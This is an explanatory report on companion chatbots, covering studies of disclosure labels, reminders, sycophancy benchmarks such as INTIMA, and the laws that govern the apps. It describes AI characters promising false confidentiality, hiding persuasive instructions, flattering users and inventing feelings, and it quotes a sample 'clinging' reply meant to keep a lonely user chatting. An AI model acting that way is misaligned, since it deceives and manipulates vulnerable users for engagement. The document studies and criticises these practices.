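Character.AI's therapist character promised confidentiality while the company stored the conversations. The company could have corrected that promise by rewriting one sentence. What a character implies by its whole manner is harder to correct. The usual remedy, a notice that the user is talking to an AI, has had little effect in experiments. Changing the character's replies is probably more effective, though few researchers have tested such changes on people who already have an AI companion.

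### Labels

A chatbot that flatters people about their quarrels makes a good test for labels, because its effect on users is well established. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with such a chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed on the screen throughout:

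- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, with a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to return to it (d between 0.11 and 0.18). But people still felt just as well understood, were about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to make peace. The experiment can't exclude a small benefit. With the strongest warning, the confidence interval for feeling in the right ran from a decrease of 0.20 standard deviations to an increase of 0.02.

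A more specific notice did reduce a chatbot's influence in another experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions.

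The plain label gave people almost no new information, unlike the instructions, which included something they couldn't have known. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

Yet the warnings about flattery also contained new information, and they failed. One possible reason is that they described only what the chatbot "may" do, whereas the quoted instructions left no doubt. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about public policy than a compliment that confirms their view of themselves. Either way, a companion app could copy the successful version by stating in Maya's profile that the company has instructed her to write first if her user stays away for a day. Nobody has tested this on companion users, and companies have little reason to volunteer it. In the policy experiment, people who saw the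 instructions rated the chatbot 5 points colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

Labels matter more where people might believe they are talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner. In emotional conversations, the AI's answers created more closeness than people's answers, but only when the researchers labelled the AI's answers as human. An app should therefore say at the outset that its characters are AI. Most companion users already know this, so whether to keep reminding them is a separate question.

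### Repeated reminders

A New York law now requires companion apps to tell users that no human is replying, and to repeat this every three hours during long sessions. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* presents their case in three parts.

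Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may not prevent attachment, since people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Reminders could even strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder can also hurt someone who has nobody else. Users who get comfort from a chatbot may be sad that it comes from a machine, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox".

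The first part agrees with the experiments on labels. The second does not fit well with the first, because reminding a user who already knows that Maya is software gives them no new reason to confide in her and could only make them think of that fact more often.

The third part is more convincing. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant told a companion how sad it was to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A pop-up reminding this user that the companion was an AI would correct no mistake and might well make them feel worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a few very isolated people. Their evidence includes the final message of one young person who died, which can't show what a reminder would have done.

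Nobody has yet shown that reminders hurt people on average. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a constant "not human" banner did not make people feel less understood, but the participants were ordinary adults having a single conversation. Researchers could randomly assign regular companion users to get reminders at fixed times, at natural breaks or not at all, and follow them for several weeks. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said such research should cover both the wording and timing of reminders.

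Until then, it makes sense to remind people when they seem to be acting on a mistake. A user who says he can't log off because Maya would be lonely needs to hear that she doesn't run while he is away. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose ideas Freire and colleagues summarise, suggests three other ways to break the illusion: a short introduction before the first conversation, regular prompts to adjust the character's personality, and moments when the chatbot steps out of its role. The prompts seem the gentlest, since a slider marked "jealous" shows the user that somebody sets Maya's moods, and nobody has to bring up his loneliness.

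However, understanding how a system works may not make people feel less close to it. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which students took week-long programming workshops with Amazon's Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it.

### Invented feelings and needs

Probably the most useful change a company can make to a character like Maya is to keep her from claiming that she was nervous or lonely, because invented feelings can create real obligations for users. If she never makes the claim, nobody has to correct it later. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people shared a chatbot's apparent feelings more when it expressed a lot of emotion than when it expressed little, with average ratings of 4.77 and 3.26, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

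Feeling for a chatbot is harmless in itself, as it is for a character in a film, but it becomes a problem when people make sacrifices for the chatbot. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, which found that some users put the chatbot's supposed needs before their own. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes accounts of teenagers' companion use in which some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or seeing people offline. These accounts come from people who chose to write about their experiences, so they don't show how common such guilt is.

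The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that an AI system should evoke emotions in users that suit its capacities and moral standing. Designers can't fully apply this rule while researchers disagree about whether language models feel anything. Designers can still remove claims that the company's records contradict, such as that the system spent the day worrying, has a job or went for a walk in the rain.

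Removing them will probably make users feel less close to the AI. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's success in their experiment to how much it disclosed about itself, but a language model has to invent any childhood it describes. A less relationship-seeking manner also makes a worse first impression, though participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues grew to like the colder models more and were no less healthy for using them. A reserved default may therefore hurt the company more than its users.

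These design choices still allow fiction. A user who wants a pirate captain should get a convincing one, with a ship and a backstory. The app needs to step in when the story starts to make demands on the user's real life, for example when the heartbroken captain tries to keep the user from going to bed.

### Scoring companionship and boundaries

Developers can check how a model handles affection before they release it. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a benchmark of 368 messages that someone seeking companionship might send, based on Reddit posts about relationships with AI. Another language model rates each reply for eight traits:

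| Traits that reinforce companionship | Traits that set boundaries |
|---|---|
| Agreeing or validating without nuance | Pointing the user towards other people |
| Human-like claims and expressions | Deferring to professionals |
| Keeping the user talking | Explaining the limits of software |
| Presenting AI as better than people | Declining a human role |

All four models in the original test reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Claude was the most likely to decline a human role when users expressed friendship or love, but when they disclosed loneliness, grief or mental illness, it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set more.

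A high score for reinforcing companionship isn't necessarily bad. The benchmark counts follow-up questions as a way of keeping users talking, but good listeners ask them too. It also scores each reply to a single message, whereas attachment usually develops over many exchanges.

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) extended the test to longer conversations in *Beyond Small Talk*. They had one language model play users who gradually revealed more painful things, gradually revealed less, or did one and then the other. They scored the replies of eight models with INTIMA and two other benchmarks, one for human-like behaviour and one for social sycophancy. They compared these replies with those of human supporters in a published collection of emotional-support chats. All eight models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored higher than the human supporters for agreement and keeping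 the user talking.

The models differed from people most clearly when users returned to ordinary subjects after opening up. During that return, the level of agreement changed in a significantly different way from the human pattern in seven of the eight models, compared with only two while users were opening up. One human supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test, then asked, "What was your score?" when the conversation turned to the result. GPT-4.1 first gave a simulated user brisk encouragement about keeping a building project within budget. After the user disclosed something painful and returned to the budget, it offered sympathy about how tough things were. The human and AI conversations followed similar patterns of disclosure but had different content, so such pairs only illustrate the statistics.

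A companion that keeps bringing up a user's distress after the conversation has moved on may keep the user in the role of someone in distress, or it may just be attentive. In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up a user's earlier panic attacks when the user only needed to find a project's marking criteria. Kwok and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether users would find such replies caring or unnecessary.

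### Acknowledging a feeling without taking sides

A companion can say "That sounds humiliating" sincerely enough without knowing what happened, because it is responding to how the user feels. "He had no right to treat you like that" judges someone who isn't there, and one side of a story isn't enough to support that judgment.

Kwok and colleagues scored emotional validation separately from accepting the user's account of the situation, and their results suggest that models can separate the two. All eight models validated feelings more than the human supporters did, but some scored higher than the supporters on accepting the user's account and at least one scored lower.

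This approach might comfort users less, since people in the studies of flattery and friendship felt less supported by a neutral chatbot than by a flattering one. Open disagreement can also annoy people. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some participants called a challenging chatbot "snarky" or "rude", and one found it strange that the chatbot was "questioning my decision not to vote".

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model could ask questions that help users think a situation through. For example, asking "What do you think she heard when you said that?" avoids both passing judgment and lecturing. INTIMA might count such a question as an attempt to keep the user talking, which is a good reason to read a model's replies as well as its score.

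### "You're the only one who understands me"

Suppose Maya's user has been worrying that his friends avoid him, and late one evening he writes this to her. The table shows three ways she could answer.

| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Clinging | "You don't know how much I needed to hear that. Nobody gets you the way I do, and I'll always be here. Stay a bit longer?" |
| Cold | "I am an AI. I do not understand or feel anything. If you are struggling, please contact a professional." |
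| Warm but accurate | "It sounds as if you've been alone with this for a while. I can help you find words for it, but I've only heard your side, and there's a lot about you that I can't see from here. You said Priya suggested lunch. She might understand more than you expect." |

The clinging reply makes three claims the system can't support. Maya had no need for him to fulfill, she can't compare herself with people she has never encountered, and only the company can decide how long she will be available. The reply then asks him to stay, so his loneliness leads him to use the app more.

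The cold reply avoids those claims but includes another, that a language model understands nothing, and nobody can be certain of that. It also doesn't address what he said, and by sending him to a professional it treats an evening of loneliness as an illness. He has just admitted something difficult, and a standard notice may leave him feeling foolish for it.

The third reply starts with his feeling and doesn't claim that Maya has feelings of her own. It corrects the word "only" by pointing out that Maya has heard just one side, which he can check. It names a particular person, which is easier to act on than advice to seek human connection. It ends without a question, so he can put the phone down.

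This reply could still go wrong. If he had no friend like Priya, a cheerful suggestion to call a friend would remind him how alone he was, and Maya would do better to ask what had made the week so hard. If she mentioned Priya every evening, the suggestion would become tiresome. A reply also can't replace help in an emergency. If he said he was thinking of killing himself, Maya should ask about his safety directly and help him reach a crisis line or someone nearby.

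Kaffee and colleagues put almost the same sentence to four models, and the real replies mixed these styles. Gemma-3's reply stated that it was an AI but added that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". The reply from o3-mini promised to be "always ready to listen" and added that the user deserved support from the people around them. Claude's reply stated that the message meant a lot to it, then encouraged the user to look after their human relationships. Phi-4's reply mentioned counsellors and expressed gladness that the user felt supported.

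### Goodbyes and other people

A companion app can say goodbye plainly, with a message such as "Good night. Good luck with the exam." The wellbeing app Flourish already does this. Chen and Hiniker extend the principle to the whole conversation, advising designers to match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and to stop ending every message with a question. A company that follows this advice will probably see users spend a little less time in its app.

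The rationale for encouraging human contact is stronger than the direct evidence for it. In the University of British Columbia's experiment, the students who became less lonely by texting a fellow student exchanged only about eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost, so even a little human contact may reduce loneliness.

However, the researchers had arranged that contact. A companion can only suggest it, and the user has to find someone, write first and risk getting no answer. A useful experiment would compare a companion that helps the user draft a message to a particular friend with one that just recommends seeing friends, and count how often users in each group then meet a friend.

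### Memory, privacy and endings

Companies can correct three other false impressions without settling any question about minds, because they control the facts. The left column lists promises that apps or their characters have made, and the right column lists suggested replacements that are accurate.

| Promise | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "Infinite" memory | "This app saves notes on some of what you say. You can read, correct and delete them here." |
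| "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" | "The company stores this chat. Here is who can read it, and what happens to it if the company is sold." |
| "Always here to listen and talk" | "We will give you 60 days' notice before we close the app or replace this character's model." |

Statements about where a user's chats go are useful only if the company keeps to them. A character can contradict the privacy page in a single improvised reply, so the developer also has to put the facts into the model's instructions and test how it answers "Will you tell anyone?" People who learn where their chats go may confide less. Their decision is better informed, but they may also lose a comfort that depended on speaking freely.

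Advance notice and data export can help users cope with losing a companion. With a few weeks' warning, users can save their chats, say goodbye or look for a replacement. A good export would include the character's description and its notes as well as the messages, since other software may not be able to use a raw transcript. A different model will still play the character differently. Notice can also prolong distress, as some teenagers' reactions to Character.AI's planned restrictions suggest. A company that must remove a dangerous feature can't always wait, and a bankrupt one may be unable to pay for 60 more days of servers unless it set the money aside when it made the promise.

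### What OpenAI says and what outsiders measure

OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its safety testing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

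The reduction is encouraging, but a relative figure doesn't show how many bad replies remain. A cut of 80% could take the failure rate from 10% to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%. OpenAI also wrote the policy, designed the test and had language models grade the answers. The figure covers conversations about distress in general and applies to a model that ChatGPT no longer uses by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced the latest replacement in August.

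The outside test by Kwok and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Sol, which still agreed with users and kept them talking more than human supporters did. This shows that a policy against unhealthy attachment still allows much behaviour that may encourage a milder kind. It doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken its policy, because a model can discourage users from relying on it exclusively and still ask too many questions.

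Companies that make companion apps have more to lose by discouraging attachment than those that make general-purpose assistants, because attachment is what they sell. The audit by Rauh and colleagues found that some apps behave very differently from what their claims to help people practise social interaction would suggest. A company's stated aims are therefore weak evidence of how its characters behave, whether it sells a companion or an assistant.

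### User choice and lost comfort

An adult who enjoys hearing that Maya missed him may fairly object to a designer removing such messages. Choice does seem to affect how well this kind of support works. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose an AI partner and got one rated it more empathetic than people who chose a human and got one rated theirs. People who wanted a human but got the AI did not rate it as more empathetic than the human partners. An AI grader rated the chatbot's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference apparently came from how people received them. Imposing one approved style on everyone could lose some of this benefit.

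But most of the measures here leave the user's options open. Freire and colleagues describe the philosopher Marchegiani's argument that false beliefs about an AI's human-like qualities reduce users' autonomy, because people then act on rules that don't fit the situation and may not do what they intend. This is too broad as a claim about users in general, since many hold no such belief, but it fits the man who stays up past midnight to spare Maya's feelings. If the app tells him that she doesn't run while he sleeps, he can still stay up, but he will do so for his own reasons.

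Banning romantic characters for all adults would be paternalistic in a way that correcting a false claim is not. Default settings fall between the two. Every company has to choose a default, and one that makes the AI clingy influences users at least as much as one that makes it reserved. A company can't justify its choice just by citing what users prefer, because in the experiment on chosen support, talking to the AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

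A stronger objection is that users could lose comfort, which matters most for people with few alternatives. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a caring chatbot relieved loneliness far more than a formal, unemotional one. A company that makes its companion cold for the sake of honesty could therefore take away something its users need.

However, that comparison doesn't show that comfort depends on invented feelings. Researchers could test this by giving lonely people one of two equally attentive companions, only one of which claims to miss them. If the companion that makes no such claim comforts people just as much, companies have little excuse for offering the other. If it comforts them less, an adult might reasonably prefer the fiction, and the app could offer it as a setting with a plain description: "Maya will say she missed you, but the program does not run between your messages."

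## What does the law require of companion AI?

A growing number of places require companies that offer companion AI to tell users that it isn't human and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Rules against flattery, invented feelings and pressure to keep chatting mostly protect children, so the law gives much less help to adults who already know they are talking to software. California's detailed set of these rules won't apply until July 2027.

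### What counts as a companion

California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that don't form relationships. A talking toy that calls itself a child's friend probably meets the definition. PARO, a robotic seal, doesn't meet it because it has no language.

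The word "capable" makes the definition depend on what a product can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026). A narrower definition would exclude the products that most users in Kirk and colleagues' survey turned to for company or support.

New York's definition excludes systems that people use primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A company could argue that people use its chatbot primarily for these purposes, even if one user talks to it every night about his divorce. Five other states avoid this argument by covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

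The table shows the main rules as they stand in early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | When it applies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | People in the EU | Since 2018 | National data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | Since February 2025 | National authorities |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | Since 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
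| California, SB 243 | All users | Since 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| China, interim measures | Users of human-like AI services | Since 15 July 2026 | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Everyone | Since August 2026 | National authorities |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Children | From 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

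Twelve US states had passed laws on companion AI by September. Three are in force, including Hawaii's, and the other nine start in 2027. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Congress has only proposals, which IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* describes. One of them, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors.

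### Telling users that it is an AI

All twelve state laws require some form of disclosure. In New York, *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a company to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state lawmaker Alex Bores said that people who know they are using AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". The experiments on labels have so far given this idea little support.

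California's rule for adults is weaker. SB 243 requires a notice only if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. Hardly anyone who downloads Replika thinks it is human, so the company may not have to give its adult users a notice. The EU AI Act has a similar exception when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. From 2027, Washington's law will at least require companies to stop their chatbots from explicitly claiming to be human to any user.

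SB 243 requires companies to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law deletes that duty, and its own reminders start only in July 2027. The text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) delays the new duties but not the deletion. Unless another law fills the gap, California's children will have no guaranteed reminders for the first half of 2027. SB 243's duty to keep sexually explicit images from known minors will also lapse for those six months.

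### Responding to suicidal statements

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". When a user expresses such thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis line or a similar service. This duty protects adults as well as children, whatever they believe about the machine. California's SB 243 has much the same rule and also requires companies to publish their protocols.

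From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, and California will publish the data. The numbers will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users are in distress, or that the software has started responding to harmless messages, such as song lyrics.

Oregon's law requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, because a single referral may do little for them.

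Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, the teenager at the centre of the Raine lawsuit. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the act lets a company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, reporting that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats, which could later serve as evidence in court, for at least three years.

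### Limits for children

Most of the state laws give minors extra protection, although New York's and Rhode Island's don't. Adam's Law is unusual in changing how the product works by default. Unless a parent decides otherwise, a companion for children must:

- have its memory of earlier conversations switched off, with some exceptions from the age of 16
- send no push notifications
- stop a continuous session after one hour
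- stop after two hours in a day, counting all of the company's companions together

If Maya's user were 14, Maya could no longer write to them first in the morning or ask about the chemistry exam a week later. These limits work even if the child doesn't notice any manipulation. They also remove some useful features, since a child may have a good reason to want a companion to remember that a grandparent died.

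A company that excludes children avoids almost all of these requirements. Eichen and Leong point out that the act then requires it only to check users' ages and explain publicly how it does so. Some companies will probably find it cheaper to exclude children than to redesign their products.

Connecticut will forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Under this test, a company could be liable for offering such a chatbot even if it took reasonable care. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the harmful behaviour. In 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill with a test similar to Connecticut's. The industry had argued that the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors, according to Newsday.

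### Flattery, claimed feelings and pressure to stay

Adam's Law covers several practices companion apps use to keep people attached. The table lists its rules for children alongside cases those rules might not cover.

| Practice | What the act tries to prevent | What may still be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented feelings | Claims to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" | A character who acts hurt without claiming to feel anything |
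| Flattery | "Excessive praise or flattery" for the context | Taking the user's side in a quarrel without praising them |
| Clinging farewells | "Discouraging the child from taking breaks" | A hook such as "One more thing before you go" |
| Selling the relationship | Purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | In-app currency sold without that suggestion |
| False intimacy | Claims of special understanding based on "a special or unique relationship" | Attentive replies that create the same impression |
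| Sudden closure | Nothing | Closing the app without notice |

The gap for farewells could be important, because the teasing hook was the most effective tactic in the experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues. The gap for flattery is just as much of a problem, since chatbots often approve of users' actions without openly praising them. A court might interpret the wording broadly enough to cover these cases, but a company can't be sure that it will.

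The act also bans dark patterns, but only in the safety features and controls it requires, so the ban doesn't cover a tiny "X" on a subscription screen.

Before releasing a new companion, a company that allows child users must assess the risks and cite the public benchmarks it consulted, so tests like INTIMA could start to influence products. Independent audits will be required from 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue in its best month was equivalent to only about $64 million a year. Until 2032, the audits will therefore cover the largest general-purpose chatbots but not most of the apps built for companionship.

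Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, including imitating a romantic partner. Fewer such rules protect adults. An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have protected every user from rewards "at unpredictable intervals" and from chatbots that encouraged more use, according to the state Assembly's analysis, *SB 243*. The legislature dropped both provisions before passing the bill.

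The EU AI Act protects adults by banning AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An extra minute and a half of chatting is unlikely to count as significant harm. Keeping a depressed user awake every night for months might, but a regulator would also have to show that the technique impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision.

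China has written rules for what its regulators call anthropomorphic interaction services. Five government bodies published them in April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the measures limit how models may behave and make providers liable for breaches. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) identifies emotional dependence as one of the risks behind the rules. The regulator's December 2025 draft also included a duty to let users leave freely.

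### Who may use the conversations

Italy used data protection law against Replika before any of the companion AI laws existed. Garante's *AI* explains why the country's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker. When the authority blocked the app in February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it didn't check ages, though it said it excluded minors. The authority found the later age checks deficient too, and opened a second investigation into how Luka trained the model. An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine in May 2025.

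Data protection law requires companies to tell people what happens to their data, so it can deal with a false promise of confidentiality. None of the findings about Replika concerns whether its characters misled anyone about love.

From July 2027, Adam's Law will bar companies from selling what children tell a companion or using it for targeted advertising. The law takes effect too late to cover Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general told the court in October that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Restrictions required by law would also bind the buyer.

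### Enforcement so far

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the state's AI companion law, but users can't sue under it, as Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains. In California, a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost a company up to $50 million.

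Families will find it harder to sue under Adam's Law because a child must have suffered actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress", and the small average changes that researchers have measured over a few weeks would not be enough.

The most prominent government cases so far are against OpenAI. Eight states sued in October, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Arizona's suit alleges that the company deceived the state's residents (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). Florida had already sued. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks its case will show other plaintiffs how to proceed and lawmakers what to prohibit, whoever wins.

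The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. An inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Headlines about an "FTC complaint", such as Mills's (2026) *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, can mislead, because advocacy groups, not the agency, made that 67-page complaint about Replika.

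### Free speech, adult choice and age checks

Adam's Law passed California's Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) records that a business coalition had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it.

American courts generally give governments more freedom to require a factual notice, such as "This is an AI", than to restrict speech because of its content. A rule against excessive flattery depends on the content of each reply, so it will be much harder to defend if a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In the Garcia case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold that a chatbot's replies were protected speech at that early stage, and the parties later settled. A state can argue that it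 is regulating the design of a product for children, but that argument is stronger for a two-hour limit or a ban on notifications than for a rule about how much praise an essay deserves.

Adam's Law can affect adults too, because a company must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. If Maya's company chose the second option, a 40-year-old man would lose her romantic replies. He would also lose the memory feature and have a two-hour limit, unless the company actually knew he was an adult.

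Checking ages creates a privacy problem. In an app, the check can be fairly discreet because another California law has the phone's operating system pass on one of four age brackets, such as 13 to 15, without a birth date. A web browser may not provide that signal, and simply stating an age won't be enough. The methods in the state's proposed regulations include face scans, identity documents, and cryptographic checks that would reveal only whether someone is a minor. Cryptographic checks would be far better for companion users, who may otherwise have to prove their identity to a company that also stores their most private conversations.
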